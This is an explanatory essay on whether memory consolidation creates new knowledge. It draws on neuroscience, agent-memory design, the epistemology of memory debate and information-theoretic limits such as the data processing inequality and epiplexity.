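# Memory as reorganisation of acquired knowledge: consolidation, continual learning and reuse in brains and AI agents

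## The claim that memory reorganises knowledge, and the terms it uses

Memory is the capacity to keep what one has learned and use it later. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it in people and animals, and engineers build it into AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a neural network trained on text) works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reading the results. Brains continue to process an experience after it ends, including during sleep, and some agents regularly reread their old logs and condense them into shorter notes. Researchers call this processing consolidation. It can stabilise a stored experience, change its form or merge it with other knowledge.

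It is unclear how much a learner can gain by going over old experience. Doing so adds no outside information, but it can put existing knowledge in better order, and combining remembered facts can lead to conclusions the learner had not reached before. The size of the gain matters to people who build agents, because an agent that could learn a great deal from its own records would need less new data and less instruction.

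### The claim and its hedge

In their survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) name four foundations for AGI, by which they mean AI that can handle demanding cognitive tasks across many domains without additional training. Embodiment is having a physical or simulated body through which to sense and act. Symbol grounding is the connection between symbols, such as words, and the things they stand for. Causality is an understanding of cause and effect. Memory covers the encoding, storage and reuse of past experience.

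Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish memory from embodiment, grounding and causality, which acquire knowledge. Memory preserves that knowledge, consolidates it and makes it available afterwards. They write that memory does not generate "fundamentally new knowledge about the world" and "mostly restructures the knowledge that has already been obtained". They add that when new knowledge does emerge in the process, it is often a result of the reorganisation itself.

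They add that memory supports lifelong learning, which they regard as an important feature of biological intelligence. It also saves effort, because a learner can reuse a solution instead of working it out again. Their example is driving, which takes constant attention at first and hardly any after enough practice. They rely here on *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021), which reviews evidence that people reuse past computations.

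All this takes up about a page, and the claim itself a paragraph, with no experiment behind it. The only reference for the hedge is *Act-In*, a 2014 paper by Versace and colleagues that proposes a theoretical model of human memory, and it matches the hedge only loosely. In that model, knowledge emerges from the coupling of present experience with past experiences. This is more than reorganising what is stored, because present experience can add new information. *Eliminating episodic memory?*, a 2024 paper on the scientific standing of memory for events, makes a similar distinction. Processes that merely preserve an event may have little capacity to generate new information, but a stored trace and a cue (whatever prompts the recall) regularly generate some together. An agent that rewrites its notes at night, with no user present, has no new cue from outside, so evidence about recall during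 a task does not settle what offline processing can do.

Another difficulty is that Mumuni and Mumuni count retrieval from outside sources, such as web portals and wikis, as memory. An agent that looks up a page it has never read has learned something about the world, so the claim is false for memory in this broad sense. It is worth testing only for memory in a narrower sense, which is keeping and processing what a learner has already taken in.

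### Kinds of memory

The usual division of memory by function comes from psychology. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a study of memory in agents that handle images as well as text, traces working memory to Baddeley and Hitch (1974), the distinction between episodic and semantic memory to Tulving (1972), and procedural memory to Squire (1992).

Working memory holds the small amount of information needed for a current task, such as a telephone number someone is dialling. Episodic memory records particular events, such as locking oneself out last Tuesday. In an agent, it is the raw log of what the agent saw, did and was told. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated world, an entry recording that Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm. The software stores the entry with a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding, which is a list of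 numbers that lets a search find entries with similar meaning.

Semantic memory is general knowledge separated from the occasions when one learned it. For example, most people know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say when they learned it. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. For agents, it may be a stored script. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a recent turn towards writing such knowledge down as "skills", which people can inspect and other agents can reuse.

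Mumuni and Mumuni describe episodic records as separate from one another, neither generalised nor accumulated, so turning many episodes into general knowledge requires consolidation. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a customer-service agent for which each request to return a product is one episode. After hundreds of similar requests, the agent might consolidate them into the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days are eligible for an express replacement. No single request contained this rule, and the requests together do not quite prove it, because a limit of eight days might fit them just as well. Consolidation of this sort selects one of several generalisations that the record allows, and the selection can be wrong.

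Three more terms concern learning over time. Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience while keeping earlier abilities, as when a translation program takes on a new language every month and still handles the ones it started with. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new, as when the program trains only on Portuguese for a month and gets much worse at Italian. Replay means reactivating stored experience, or presenting it to the learner again, after the event. For example, the program's developers could mix old Italian sentences into the Portuguese training. Neuroscientists use the same word for brain activity that repeats an earlier experience. In the theory of complementary learning systems, replay helps transfer what a fast store for episodes has recorded into a slower store for general knowledge.

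### Where an AI system keeps what it knows

Suppose that on Monday someone tells an office agent that Ana's office is in the north wing. The agent's developers can store that fact in any of three places.

One place to store the fact is the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that hold what it has learned. The developers would put it there by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on text that includes the fact. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this parametric memory and notes that the new numbers can go either into the original model or into a small add-on module that leaves the original unchanged. The model can then answer without looking anything up, but the fact is no longer a separate item that someone could inspect and correct.

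Another place is the context, the text that a language model receives at the time of use: its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. During Monday's conversation, the fact about Ana is in the context. Both *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* and Mumuni and Mumuni compare the context window to working memory because it has limited room and its contents do not last.

Written memory is text that the agent stores outside the model and later reads back into its context. On Monday evening, the agent could save a line saying that Ana sits in the north wing. The line remains after the conversation ends, and anyone with access can edit it, but it has no effect until the agent finds it and puts it back into the context.

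Mumuni and Mumuni make a mistake about the context. They list in-context learning beside fine-tuning as a technique that adds knowledge by modifying the model's parameters, and they go on to say that such changes invariably lose important information, which they identify with catastrophic forgetting. In-context learning does not modify parameters. It is the ability of a model to pick up a fact or a pattern from its context and use it while the weights stay as they were. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) writes it as a conditional probability. Given worked examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)$ and a new question $x_{test}$, the model draws its answer from

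$$P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_K, y_K, x_{test}),$$

and $P$, the model itself, is the same before and after. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) sets the two routes side by side. A model with frozen weights can compute a temporary memory from the data and predict with its help, or training can write the data into the weights, after which the model predicts with an empty context.

The confusion may have a respectable origin, because a line of research describes in-context learning as an "implicit" update of the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact version. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes the result to a further layer with a weight matrix $W$. Write $A(x)$ for what the attention layer produces from a query $x$ alone, $A(C,x)$ for what it produces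 when there is also a context $C$, and $\delta$ for the difference $A(C,x) - A(x)$. Now define a change to the weights:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W\delta$, so $(W + \Delta W)A(x) = W A(C,x)$. The altered weights without the context produce exactly what the original weights produce with it. The hardware performs only the ordinary pass with the context in place, and Dherin and colleagues state that it never computes the update. The formula for $\Delta W$ contains $x$, so a different query requires a different $\Delta W$.

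Reading a bad document can spoil an agent's answers in one conversation, but it cannot damage the model's abilities in the next, which starts from the same weights. Fine-tuning can damage those abilities, but "invariably" is too strong, and Mumuni and Mumuni go on to list several remedies, such as freezing some of the weights.

### Three senses of "new knowledge"

On Tuesday someone tells the same agent that the north wing is closed on Fridays. That night, with no messages coming in, the agent reviews its log and concludes that nobody can visit Ana there on Friday. Whether this conclusion counts as new knowledge depends on what "new knowledge" means.

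It might mean new evidence: information about the world that neither the stored experience nor the learner's prior knowledge contained. A message from Ana on Wednesday saying that she had moved to the south wing would be new evidence, because the agent could not have learned this by rereading its entries for Monday and Tuesday. The overnight conclusion is not new evidence, because the agent drew it from its log and its prior knowledge. The definition includes prior knowledge because the agent knew from training, not from the log, that a closed wing keeps visitors out.

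The phrase might instead mean derived knowledge, a conclusion that the stored material already supports but that the learner can't use until it has done some processing. The agent gained this kind of knowledge overnight. Without it, when a visitor asked a question on Friday morning, the agent might have looked up Ana's office and sent the visitor to a locked door.

Or it might mean new justification, where remembering gives the believer new grounds for a belief. Suppose the agent already believed, on a hunch, that nobody could visit Ana in her office on Friday. Recalling the two statements doesn't change what the agent believes, but it gives the agent a reason for that belief.

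Derived knowledge is worth distinguishing from stored knowledge because learners don't immediately see everything that follows from what they have stored. In *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration*, Varga and Manns (2021) had 80 young adults read 60 facts that formed 30 pairs, with two to four other facts between the members of a pair. For example, one fact could be that apple seeds are called pips, and the other that cyanide is found in pips. Nobody told the participants that the facts could be combined. After a break of five to ten minutes, they had to complete sentences such as one stating that apple seeds contain cyanide, and their scores varied widely. An earlier experiment had shown that people generally needed both facts of a pair to get the answer, and Varga and Manns excluded the one pair that failed this check from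 their analysis.

Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, used the same task to test whether a weak electric current through the scalp would help. It did not raise the average score. The comparison groups, who wore the electrodes but got no sustained current, derived on average 12.39 of the 30 combined facts in one experiment and 14.40 in the other. They missed more than half even though they had read everything they needed about a quarter of an hour earlier. The score counts only the combined answers, so some misses may be due to forgetting one of the two facts. But in the first experiment, participants who had noticed that some of the facts were related averaged 16.30, against 11.48 for those who had not, which suggests that some misses occurred because participants never brought the two facts together.

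Language models show the same gap when they answer without writing out intermediate steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on invented facts and found that it could store two linked facts in its weights and still fail to combine them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with eight billion weights, reached about 50 per cent on a very simple two-step question about birth years.

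If the claim is about new evidence, it is close to true by definition, provided memory means only keeping and processing what the learner already has. If the claim is about derived knowledge, its hedge already allows for exceptions. It remains open how much a learner can derive from what it has stored, and whether the result is ever so far from the original entries that "restructuring" describes it poorly. Mumuni and Mumuni take no position on justification.

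They also leave it unclear where memory stops and reasoning begins. Causal reasoning is on their list of abilities that acquire knowledge, and the office agent reached its conclusion by reasoning, although only over stored entries and what it knew from training. The gain could be credited to either memory or reasoning. It seems better to classify the process by what material it used and when it happened. The agent was processing stored experience after acquiring it, so this counts as consolidation even though it involved reasoning.

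Such a night can also produce notes that are not knowledge in any of these senses. For example, the agent might have noted from the same two entries that Ana does not work on Fridays. That note is short, general and new to the agent, but neither entry supports it. If the agent then deletes the log to save space, nothing left in its records would reveal the mistake.

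## Philosophical arguments about whether memory can produce new knowledge

An AI agent that deletes its log after writing a summary keeps its conclusions but loses what supported them. People also often keep a belief after forgetting how they acquired it. Most adults believe that an assassin shot Abraham Lincoln in Ford's Theatre, but few could name the teacher or book they learned it from. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask what makes such a belief reasonable now, and they call whatever does so its justification. On some theories, the justification is the believer's evidence, and on others it is the reliability of the process that produced the belief.

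Preservationists think that memory can at best preserve justification from another source, such as perception, reasoning or testimony. Generativists, also called generationists, think that memory can create justification. Most of the generativists' arguments concern new justification. A few concern derived knowledge, and only one comes close to involving new evidence, in a narrow sense. Generativism could therefore be true without refuting Mumuni and Mumuni, whose claim is about knowledge of the world.

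### Two theses with one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* distinguishes two meanings of "preservationism". The one that generativists deny, more clearly called anti-generativism, sets a limit on memory. Lackey's *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005) attacks this thesis, stating it as follows: someone knows or justifiably believes a proposition from memory at time T2 only if (i) they already knew or justifiably believed it at an earlier time T1, and (ii) their knowledge or justification at T1 came from a source other than memory.

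The second thesis is that a justified belief held in memory stays justified. It would explain why the belief about Lincoln is still reasonable, and it is compatible with generativism, because memory could preserve the justification of old beliefs and also create justification for new ones. One difficulty is that someone who has forgotten very strong evidence would seem to have somewhat weaker grounds than before. Another arises if this person then learns that the forgotten evidence was bad. If the belief is still justified, it is justified even though its only support has been discredited. If it is not, the person has lost justification by learning something that seemed to have no bearing on the belief.

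Most of the literature is about anti-generativism, and that is what philosophers usually mean by "preservationism".

### The case for preservation

The preservationist view is the common-sense one. Memory seems to store information from other sources without adding any, so it is natural to suppose that it adds no justification either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have treated this view as the default and left its opponents to do the arguing. Senor, one of its main defenders, says memory's job is to preserve beliefs and their justification, and objects to the idea that a belief could "become justified simply on the basis of being retained". Jackson expresses the same idea as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that what comes out of memory is no better than what went in.

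If recalling a belief added to its justification, a belief recalled often would be better justified than an equally well supported belief recalled rarely. Wang and Michaelian (2026), in *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory*, raise this problem for the view that the mere feeling of remembering justifies a belief. The problem applies to written memory too. An agent that has reread a note every morning for six months has no more reason to trust it than it had on the first day, if nothing has tested the note since.

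### Forgetting a reason for doubt

Lackey's attack relies on defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that cancel the justification a belief would otherwise have. In one of Lackey's cases, friends at college persuade Nora that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an extremely reliable person whom she knows to be an atheist, then tells her that Hitler had a Christian upbringing. Caught off guard, she forgets to apply her friends' warning and believes him. Several years later she no longer remembers the warning but still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey concludes that the belief was unjustified at first but is now justified, and even counts as knowledge, although Nora has learned nothing new since.

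Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, offers two replies. One is that a defeater can still undermine a belief after the believer has forgotten it. Forgotten evidence still supports the belief about Lincoln, so a forgotten doubt should still count against Nora's belief. Lackey answers that the two kinds of forgetting can have different effects, and other philosophers add that Nora no longer has any reason to stop believing. The disagreement rests on differing intuitions.

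Senor's other reply does not depend on them. A museum visitor sees a red parchment and then reads a sign saying that red light illuminates the exhibit. The visitor doesn't know that the sign is left over from an earlier display. Seeing the parchment gave the visitor prima facie justification for believing it was red, which is enough unless something defeats it, as the sign did. Nobody concludes from this that perception fails to generate justification. A source therefore counts as generative if it supplies prima facie justification. Nora had that from Calvin from the start, and forgetting only removed what had defeated it.

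This seems right, and Lackey's companion case shows it even more clearly. Arthur hears from his aunt that the mayor takes bribes. The news media, which Arthur never follows, falsely deny it, and later the cover-up becomes public knowledge. If Arthur's belief is in better standing afterwards, that is because of events in the town and not his memory. Senor doubts that the belief's standing improves at all. He compares Arthur to a man who evades the sales tax when buying a car. Repealing the tax later does not make the purchase legitimate.

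These cases, then, concern new justification at most. Nora has no new evidence and has derived nothing. She has less information than before. An agent could become more confident in the same way by deleting a warning about one of its sources.

### Details noticed only afterwards

Suppose a man giving a conference talk sees a colleague in the audience but is too absorbed in speaking to form any belief about it. That evening his wife asks who was there, and he remembers the colleague and tells her. Wang and Michaelian give this example, and Owens and Lackey both rely on similar cases. The man's belief that his colleague was there is new, and Lackey argues that it is justified so long as his memory was working reliably.

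Senor accepts that there is an "obvious sense" in which memory is generative here. Michaelian points out, however, that the information was not new, because memory had stored it all along. Bernecker uses the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification. Someone has propositional justification for a claim if they have good reasons to believe it, whether or not they do, and doxastic justification if they believe it for those reasons. The speaker had good reasons as soon as he saw his colleague, so the propositional justification came from perception, and memory contributed only the step from having reasons to believing.

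That step is a clear case of derived knowledge, since his wife's question prompted the search but gave him no information about who had come. A preservationist can therefore be right about justification and still accept that memory can produce derived knowledge, which is the gain that matters to someone building an agent.

Boyle makes a related argument about understanding, which Wang and Michaelian illustrate with three friends choosing a film. Dennis suggests one about rabbits. James winks at him repeatedly and presses for a thriller. Dennis is puzzled, because James doesn't usually like thrillers. Later Dennis sees a post in which the third friend, Christina, mourns her pet rabbit. When he recalls the conversation, he understands what James was doing, something he could not have worked out at the time. But he needed new evidence from the post, so the case does not show what someone could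 gain by going over old experience alone.

### Content built during recall

Wang and Michaelian place the arguments from lost defeaters, new beliefs and understanding in a first wave of generativism, which Lackey led. A second wave starts from the idea that remembering can add content that the original experience lacked. Michaelian (2011), in *Generative memory*, bases this idea on psychological research on constructive memory. When people store an experience, they select parts of it, keep the gist, interpret it using what they already know and integrate the results. When they recall it, they combine what is left with general knowledge to form something like a hypothesis about what happened. One result is boundary extension, in which people remember seeing more of a scene than they did.

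Michaelian also counts consolidation as constructive. If the brain replays episodes until it finds their common structure, it may form a generalisation that no single episode supplied.

The argument that memory can generate justification relies on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Memory sometimes produces a belief whose content it never received. If it does so reliably, the belief is justified, and its justification does not come from an earlier belief. Michaelian calls this view radical generationism. Moderate generationism, which he attributes to Lackey, covers only new beliefs whose content was already stored in memory.

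Whether memory can produce new knowledge depends largely on whether constructive memory is reliable. Michaelian's definition of remembering requires a reliable memory system, so the definition can't be evidence that people's actual recall is reliable. He also gives an independent argument based on research on source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a memory came from. Memories of real events usually contain more perceptual detail than memories of imagined ones, so detail is a useful but fallible sign that an event happened. This makes it plausible that memory is reliable on the whole, but it doesn't show that each kind of content added by memory is reliable, and experiments have produced detailed memories of events that never took place.

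Miyazono and Tooming (2023) argue in *On the Putative Epistemic Generativity of Memory and Imagination* that new content does not by itself bring new justification. In every case, they argue, either the person is not justified in believing the added content, or they already had propositional justification for it from another source. Suppose Naomi imagines a nurse taking a skin sample from her finger, and later seems to remember that it happened. She has no justification for believing it. In an example from Tooming and Miyazono's (2024) *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, a person sees three trees beside a road but remembers five. If she is justified in believing in the extra trees, it is probably because what she saw already gave her grounds to infer them.

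Wang and Michaelian defend reliabilism. Reliabilists can define propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification, so they can focus on whether a reliable process produced the belief that the person actually holds. Grounds that Naomi never used are then irrelevant. Wang and Michaelian also deny that imagining and then misremembering is a separate process, and would assess the reliability of memory as a whole. This second reply is less persuasive because memory as a whole may be reliable while one recognisable kind of recall is usually wrong, and someone who knows which kind they are dealing with should take that into account.

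Frise points out that reliabilism also allows memory to justify a previously unjustified belief. Suppose someone retains an unjustified belief about an event, then independently reconstructs the event in memory and holds the belief for that reason too. If the reconstruction is reliable, the belief is now justified. Some reliabilists will find this hard to accept because they expected their theory to rule it out.

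Tooming and Miyazono, who are generativists, think one type of case escapes their dilemma. Naomi remembers scoring a difficult goal as a child. She fell as she shot and lost sight of the ball until it was in the net, yet she remembers its whole flight. Her memory filled the gap using the principle that objects move along continuous paths. They suggest that memory can use this principle while conscious inference has no access to it. If so, Naomi had no earlier justification from another source. They support this with an experiment by Strickland and Keil, in which participants often reported seeing a foot make contact with a ball when the video had left out the contact but shown the ball's flight.

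The experiment shows that people fill gaps. It is weaker evidence that they could not have inferred the same belief, since anyone who sees a kick and then a ball in the net can work out that the ball travelled from the foot to the net. The ball's exact path is harder to infer, but it is also what Naomi is most likely to get wrong.

Whoever is right about justification, the added content in these cases is at best derived knowledge. Naomi never saw the fourth and fifth trees. If she is right about them, it is because of the trees she did see and what she knew about how rows of trees continue.

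### A memory's information about its own origin

Fernández's argument applies even when memory fills no gaps. Suppose Naomi saw the ball all the way into the net and remembers its flight exactly. On Fernández's account, her memory represents the goal and also represents itself as coming from her experience of the goal. Her original experience could not have included the second part, because the memory did not exist yet. He argues that no other faculty could have supplied it either. If the process is reliable, she is justified in believing something that no earlier source justified.

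Wang and Michaelian call this view of memory's content unorthodox and do not assess it. Ordinary recall may not include any claim about its own source, and people may instead work out the source separately when they need to. If Fernández is right, this is the one argument in which something like new evidence appears, since Naomi's original experience did not include the fact that she now has a memory with a certain origin. But that fact is about her memory, and she learns nothing more about the match from it. It mainly improves her justification by helping her decide how far to trust the rest of the memory, because a goal she saw herself is better supported than one she only heard about.

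### Forgetting that makes a belief safer

Bernecker and Grundmann, in *Knowledge from Forgetting*, argue that memory can turn an unjustified belief into a justified one by leaving out details. In Wang and Michaelian's illustration, a woman talking to a colleague comes to believe that his tie has diagonal stripes in particular shades of blue, brown and grey. Her attention is on the conversation, so she could easily be wrong about the details. Later she remembers only that his tie had some sort of pattern, and she is much less likely to be wrong about that.

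The gain in probability is a matter of logic. If a detailed claim $A$ entails a vaguer claim $B$, then

$$P(B) \geq P(A),$$

because $B$ is true whenever $A$ is and may be true in other cases too. Miyazono and Tooming do not accept that this creates propositional justification, and a preservationist can say that the woman had good reason to believe in some pattern as soon as she saw the tie. The example involves no new evidence. What changes is that she now holds a belief her original glance could support.

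Consolidation can involve both leaving out detail and generalising, but the two are different. When a customer-service agent reduces one request to "a customer returned a damaged item", its record becomes vaguer and less likely to be false. The inequality does not show the same for the seven-day replacement rule, because that rule also covers requests the agent has never seen.

### Compromises and the state of the debate

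Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Teroni suggests that episodic memory may generate justification while semantic memory only preserves it. Huemer and Senor allow that memory may justify a new belief but not an unjustified belief that it has stored. Audi proposes that memory can generate justification but not knowledge.

In their review, Wang and Michaelian conclude that generativism is now the dominant position and that few philosophers have defended preservationism in recent years. Michaelian is a leading advocate of generativism, so this assessment comes from a participant in the debate. They also report that generativists disagree about what makes memory generative, and they leave open whether preservationism can regain support.

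The compromises differ on whether memory can justify consolidated knowledge. A general rule drawn from many episodes belongs to semantic memory, so on Teroni's division memory could only preserve whatever justification the rule already had. But the rule is also a new belief, so on Huemer and Senor's view memory might justify it.

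## Mathematical limits on what can be gained from stored data

Whether or not memory can justify a rule drawn from many episodes, there is a limit to how much evidence about the world the rule can carry. Information theory states that limit exactly, in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Ana's office is equally likely to be any of eight rooms, four in each wing. Finding it takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits. A note that places her in the north wing leaves four rooms, or two bits. The mutual information between the note and her location is therefore one bit. In symbols,

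$$I(W;M) = H(W) - H(W \mid M),$$

where $W$ is the state of the world, $M$ is the stored data and $H$, the entropy, is the average uncertainty in bits.

### The data processing inequality

Let $M'$ be what an agent has after reorganising $M$. If the agent used nothing except $M$, the world can affect $M'$ only through $M$, which gives the chain $W \to M \to M'$. The data processing inequality then holds:

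$$I(W;M') \leq I(W;M).$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that $M$ and $M'$ jointly carry about the world:

$$I(W;M) + I(W;M' \mid M) = I(W;M') + I(W;M \mid M').$$

The second term on the left is what $M'$ adds for someone who already has $M$, which is zero because the agent made $M'$ from $M$ alone. The second term on the right is what the rewriting lost, which cannot be negative. This also holds if the rewriting is partly random, as when a language model samples its words.

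This is the strongest form of Mumuni and Mumuni's claim, and it also applies to generalisations. If $W$ is the company's actual returns policy, the customer-service agent's seven-day rule contains no more information about $W$ than the old requests did, however definite the rule sounds.

The two sides are equal when the rewriting loses nothing relevant to $W$. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *Memory systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives an example from animal learning. A mouse smells an odour and then gets water after a variable delay, except on one trial in ten, when no water comes. To predict the water, the mouse needs only a belief state, not a memory of every odour and drop. The belief state is the probability, given everything sensed so far, that the mouse is still waiting or already between trials,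 and for how long. An agent could delete a log on the same principle and keep only a summary. But the summary is sufficient only for the question it was made for, and the mouse's belief state can't be used to work out later which odour came on a particular day.

### What the processor already knows

It is easy to miss the condition that $M'$ depends on $M$ alone. A language model that condenses an agent's notes also uses what it learned in training. If $P$ stands for this prior knowledge, the chain becomes $W \to (M,P) \to M'$, and the limit is higher:

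$$I(W;M') \leq I(W;M,P) = I(W;M) + I(W;P \mid M).$$

Suppose one of the notes records that a colleague plans to visit the Paris office on 14 July. Using its training, the model adds that the office will probably be closed because that day is a public holiday in France. The new note contains information about the world that the old one lacked, and a program without that training could not have extracted it. But the agent as a whole has gained no evidence, because $I(W;M',P) \leq I(W;M,P)$ when prior knowledge $P$ is counted on both sides. When a language model rewrites memories, improvements in the notes may come more from the model's training than from the agent's experience.

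The bound must also include any other information that reaches the agent overnight, such as the result of running a command on a real server, but calculation alone does not increase the bound.

### Information that a learner cannot yet use

Suppose an agent has stored the number 8051 and knows that it is the product of two primes. The only possible pair, $W$, is 83 and 97. The stored data $M$ therefore leave no uncertainty about $W$, so $H(W \mid M) = 0$ and writing down the factors adds no information. But an agent that needs the smaller factor still has to compute it. If it tries each prime in ascending order, it succeeds on the twenty-third. An agent that notices that 8051 is $90^2 - 7^2$ can factor it as $(90-7)(90+7)$ almost at once.

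Either way, the agent ends up with derived knowledge. The inequality does not count this gain because it measures uncertainty for a reasoner with unlimited time. Limited time hardly matters when factoring small numbers, but no published method can factor the product of two 300-digit primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, although the product determines its factors just as completely.

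*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) draws the same distinction, between potential and realised knowledge. Someone who has learned the rules of mathematics has potential knowledge of every theorem that follows from them. Realised knowledge is the small part that anyone has worked out. *Memory systems* includes the distinction in its definition of memory as "computationally accessible information about the past". On that definition, 83 and 97 are not in the agent's memory until it has calculated them, so processing can add to memory without adding evidence.

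### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure the gain that the inequality leaves out. They start from three statements that hold mathematically for an observer with unlimited computing power but seem to conflict with practice.

One limit is that deterministic processing cannot create information. For any fixed transformation $f$, $H(f(X)) \leq H(X)$, where $H$ is Shannon entropy. Yet developers improve language models by training them on synthetic data, which other models have produced from existing text.

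Information theory also implies that the order of the data makes no difference to the total information, because $H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) + H(X \mid Y)$. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse, and predicting a product from its two prime factors is easier than predicting the factors from the product.

A simple process may generate data that teach a model more than simple things. This would contradict the remaining statement, that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated them. For example, the writer of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

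Finzi and colleagues resolve these conflicts by limiting the observer's computing time and separating structure from noise. Take a dataset $X$ and a time limit $T$, and consider every program $Q$ that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Let $Q^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|Q| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions, so surprising data cost more. The two quantities are then

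$$S_T(X) = |Q^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{Q^*(X)}\right].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find. $H_T$, the time-bounded entropy, measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it completely. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats all outcomes as equally likely. A pseudorandom generator computes a long string of $n$ bits from a short seed of $k$ bits, so the ordinary entropy of its output is at most $k$. Finzi and colleagues consider an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. They prove that for a secure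 generator the time-bounded entropy is nearly $n$ while the epiplexity stays close to constant, so the information that computation creates in the time-bounded sense is all noise.

Nobody can search through every possible program, so in practice they train neural networks and look at the loss, the number of bits a network needs to encode each new item before training on it. If $Q_i$ is the network after $i$ training steps, $Z_i$ the next item and $Q_N$ the final network, the estimate is

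$$|Q_N| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{Q_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{Q_N(Z_i)}\right).$$

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the losses on five successive items during training are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and the finished network's loss would be 4 bits on each. The excess is 6 + 3 + 1, so the network has absorbed about 10 bits of structure. The area is large when the loss declines slowly over a long period. It is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

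This is a rough estimate. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, in which a student network learns from samples that a teacher network generates. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. A logarithm grows very slowly, so the evidence for larger amounts comes from the measurements rather than the theory.

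### What computation and reordering can add

Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata show how much depends on the kind of processing. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset contained 100 million tokens, the units of data a language model reads.

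Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models quickly learned to predict the outcome, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, with maximum entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. The programs that generated the three datasets were almost identical and ran for the same number of steps, so the amount of computation used to generate data is a poor guide to how much a learner can learn from it.

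One of their general results helps explain the difference. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation can increase the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by little more than the program's length, provided the observer has enough extra time to run the program. Turning a log into a neat table is therefore unlikely to create much for a model to learn, even if the table is quicker to read.

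In another experiment, the models had to fill in missing data. Each case began with 32 random bits, and the computer applied rule 30 four times. The models were given the original bits with $h$ of them removed and had to predict the result. Their loss settled at $h$ bits, the best possible score, since $h$ missing bits leave $2^h$ possible starting states. The computing needed to reach this score grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the models were testing every possible state and discarding those that did not fit. The program that generated the data only runs forwards and does no such search. As long as $h$ was small enough for the models to handle, hiding more bits raised the epiplexity, meaning there was more for the models to learn.

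The result closest to consolidation comes from chess. Finzi and colleagues trained models on Lichess games in two formats, one listing the moves and then the final position, and the other giving the final position first. Both formats contain the same information, and the moves alone determine the final position. With the position first, the games were harder to predict but epiplexity was higher, probably because the model had to infer how the position had come about. After further training on two new tasks, the models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

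This is good evidence that reorganising data can help by itself, since the reorganised data contained no new games. But the evidence comes from one dataset and only one of two tasks, and the difference in epiplexity disappeared when the models had little computing power.

Their most striking example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and became stronger than any human player. The rules and the training algorithm take little space to describe, but the finished network fills megabytes. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, and the network would be unnecessary. Real computers can't search that far, so AlphaZero needs the patterns stored in its network to play well.

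AlphaZero derived all of its vast knowledge of chess from the rules, and "restructuring" seems a weak word for getting from those rules to superhuman play. But the rules of chess settle every question about the game, and the program can generate new positions and check the outcomes indefinitely. An office agent's log doesn't determine where Ana will sit next month, so the agent can't find that out by rereading it. AlphaZero's success in a closed domain therefore gives little idea of how much can be derived from an ordinary log.

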